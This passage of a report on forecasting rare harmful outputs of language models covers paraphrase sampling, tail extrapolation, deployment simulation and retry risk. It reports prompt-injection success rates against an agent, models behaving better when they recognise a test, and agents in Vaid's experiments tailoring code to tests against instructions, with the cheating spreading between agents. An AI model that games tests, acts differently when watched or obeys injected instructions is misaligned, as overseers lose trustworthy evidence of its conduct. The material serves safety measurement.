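Even the ranking of the models depends on the number of draws. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 draws per request.

Another model, Grok-3, paraphrased each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to pick the paraphrase most likely to produce harm, then sampled 100 new answers to it. They needed new answers because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. With the chosen paraphrase, 100 answers were enough to find a harmful one for roughly as many requests as 10,000 answers with the original wording.

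One paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. If users chose among the 25 paraphrases equally often, that paraphrase alone would bring the average probability to at least 0.0076, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original question.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Since no test can include every prompt, some researchers try to predict the worst ones from a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each test prompt produces a given behaviour. They convert this probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

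log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, for an n much larger than the number of prompts tested. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten. It reaches 4.5 at one prompt in 10,000 and about 2.5 at one in a million, so the forecast p for the riskiest of a million prompts is about 3 in 1,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁶·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast would have been a ninth as large.

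Jones and colleagues use such a line to forecast the highest p among n prompts, the share of prompts whose p exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each prompt once. They tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Errors are averaged in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

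| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually informative but occasionally fails badly. Of its errors, 34 percent were underestimates.

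Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which the software can compute without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and searched them for a keyword. The error in the highest p fell to 0.17, partly because the probabilities were much larger.

The extrapolation depends mostly on the assumption about the tail. In extreme-value theory, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail gives the straight line. They justify the choice by analogy with the regular fall in a model's prediction error during training, and by the fit to their data. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests and used prompts from the same distribution.

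*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports that the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. Here the forecast was of the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. A forecast can be too low because the tail is heavier than the line assumes, or because the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then come from ordinary prompts and carry little information about the rare ones.

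To fix this, the paper proposes fine-tuning the model until the line fits. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in an artificial password game. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut it about threefold. Both versions used training inputs of the same kinds as the test inputs, so neither result shows that the forecast would be accurate for an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

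Angell and colleagues make a related forecast from direct estimates of harm. If a share F of prompts has p at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. When one prompt in 1,000 is above the threshold, this chance is 63 percent for 1,000 prompts and more than 99 percent for 5,000. They estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases, and their forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70 percent.

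This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but for any threshold above the highest risk among the test prompts, F equals 1 and the forecast is zero, however large n is. The random split also made the task easier. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and almost every request had some in both parts, so the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of requests that also appeared in the other part.

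### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate between models instead of between prompts. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post, they blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. A setting α runs from 0 for the modified version to 1 for the original. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to α = 1.

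For example, if the model complies 10 percent of the time at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the forecast for the original (α = 1) is 10⁻⁵. If the true curve falls twice as steeply after 0.8, the actual rate is 10⁻⁷. Importance sampling would correct for this bend on average. Extrapolation would miss it, but avoids the collapse of the importance weights.

The test used requests with which Qwen had never complied in 100 draws. The method had to distinguish requests that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 draws from those that produced none, and it matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws. But this test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates p, so forecasts that were all a hundred times too low would have scored just as well. The method also beat importance sampling, though the proposal was the fully altered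 model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the importance weights under control.

Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

### From test prompts to real traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts of a model's behaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. Across 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by about a factor of ten. Imperfect simulation, such as tools that behaved differently from the real ones, caused most of the large errors, and changes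 in what users asked caused fewer.

Realistic prompts also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real traffic, whereas it classified almost all items from traditional tests as tests. If good behaviour depends on recognising the test, drawing more outputs gives a more precise estimate of p under test conditions, not of p in real use.

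These results concern fairly common faults. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 12,500 cases a day at ChatGPT's 2025 traffic.

### Users who try again

A user who tries 1,000 times against a risk p of one in 10,000 per try has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent, of getting at least one harmful answer. After 10,000 tries, the chance is 63 percent. To keep the chance below 1 percent over 1,000 tries, p must be about 10⁻⁵ or lower.

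The calculation assumes every try has the same risk. Suppose instead that one wording in 1,000 produces harm 10 percent of the time and the others never do, so the average risk is still one in 10,000. A user who repeats a single randomly chosen wording 1,000 times has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer. Changing the wording each time brings the chance back to 9.5 percent. If the user also keeps a wording once it has worked, the expected number of harmful answers in 1,000 tries rises from 0.1 to about 5.

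Retrying therefore selects among inputs. Picking one of K prompts drawn from the test distribution can raise the risk at most K-fold, for the same reason that best-of-K can raise a response's probability at most K-fold. But an attacker who adapts can use prompts that the test distribution would never produce, and the test puts no limit on the risk from those prompts. This is why the RePULSe experiments included a separate test with optimised prompts.

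Attackers can also exploit the judge's errors. A judge that misses 5 percent of harmful answers reduces a risk of one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. But if all the answers it misses share one style and a user learns to request that style, the judge catches none of the harmful answers and the risk returns to at least one in 10,000.

In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the success of prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing an attacker's instructions, depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, drawing on the model's system card of February 2026, reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.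 If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so attacks probably fail every time in some cases and succeed early in others.

A long series of failed attacks is also weaker evidence than a long series of harmless outputs. By the zero-failure rule, 6,000 independent failed attacks support a success rate below one in 2,000, but only for attackers like those who tried. Willison (2026) discusses a series of 6,000 failed attacks, points out that there is still no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and advises against deploying systems where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

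### Agents that see one another's work

When agents share their work, one bad output can become part of the next agent's prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, but 7 percent of agents working alone cheated this way. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

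Teammates worked on the same problem, so part of this gap could arise because some problems make every agent more likely to cheat. Experiments with planted records remove that explanation. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, the main model, and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. Luna's high starting rate seems to come from telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that were told this and saw no cheat, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that were not told. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

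Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

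Such spread can make the expected number of agents that cheat much higher than tests of isolated agents would suggest. Suppose each of 256 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of cheating unprompted, and cheating then spreads from the first agent that cheats to 30 percent of the network. The chance of any cheating is 2.5 percent with or without the spread, but the expected number of agents that cheat rises from 0.026 to about 2, and the risk per agent rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 130. Multiplying p by volume still gives the right expected count if p is the average risk inside the network, but a test of isolated agents does not measure that average.

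Interaction between agents also weakens verification. Thirty million harmless outputs support p < 10⁻⁷ if the outputs are independent. If they come from networks of 256 agents with one output each, the test contains only about 117,000 independent networks, which gives an upper bound of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the chance of an incident per network. If an incident can affect every output in a network, the bound on the risk per output is also 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 256 times weaker than the bound for independent outputs.

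Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. The results therefore show that misbehaviour can spread, but not how fast a rarer and more serious harm would. In a real incident with OpenAI agents, unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm via a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, but the strength of the effect is unclear. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

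A rejected output can still spread. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code stayed visible in this record, whereas ordinary rejection sampling discards it. Vaid leaves open whether deleting the rejected code would stop the spread.
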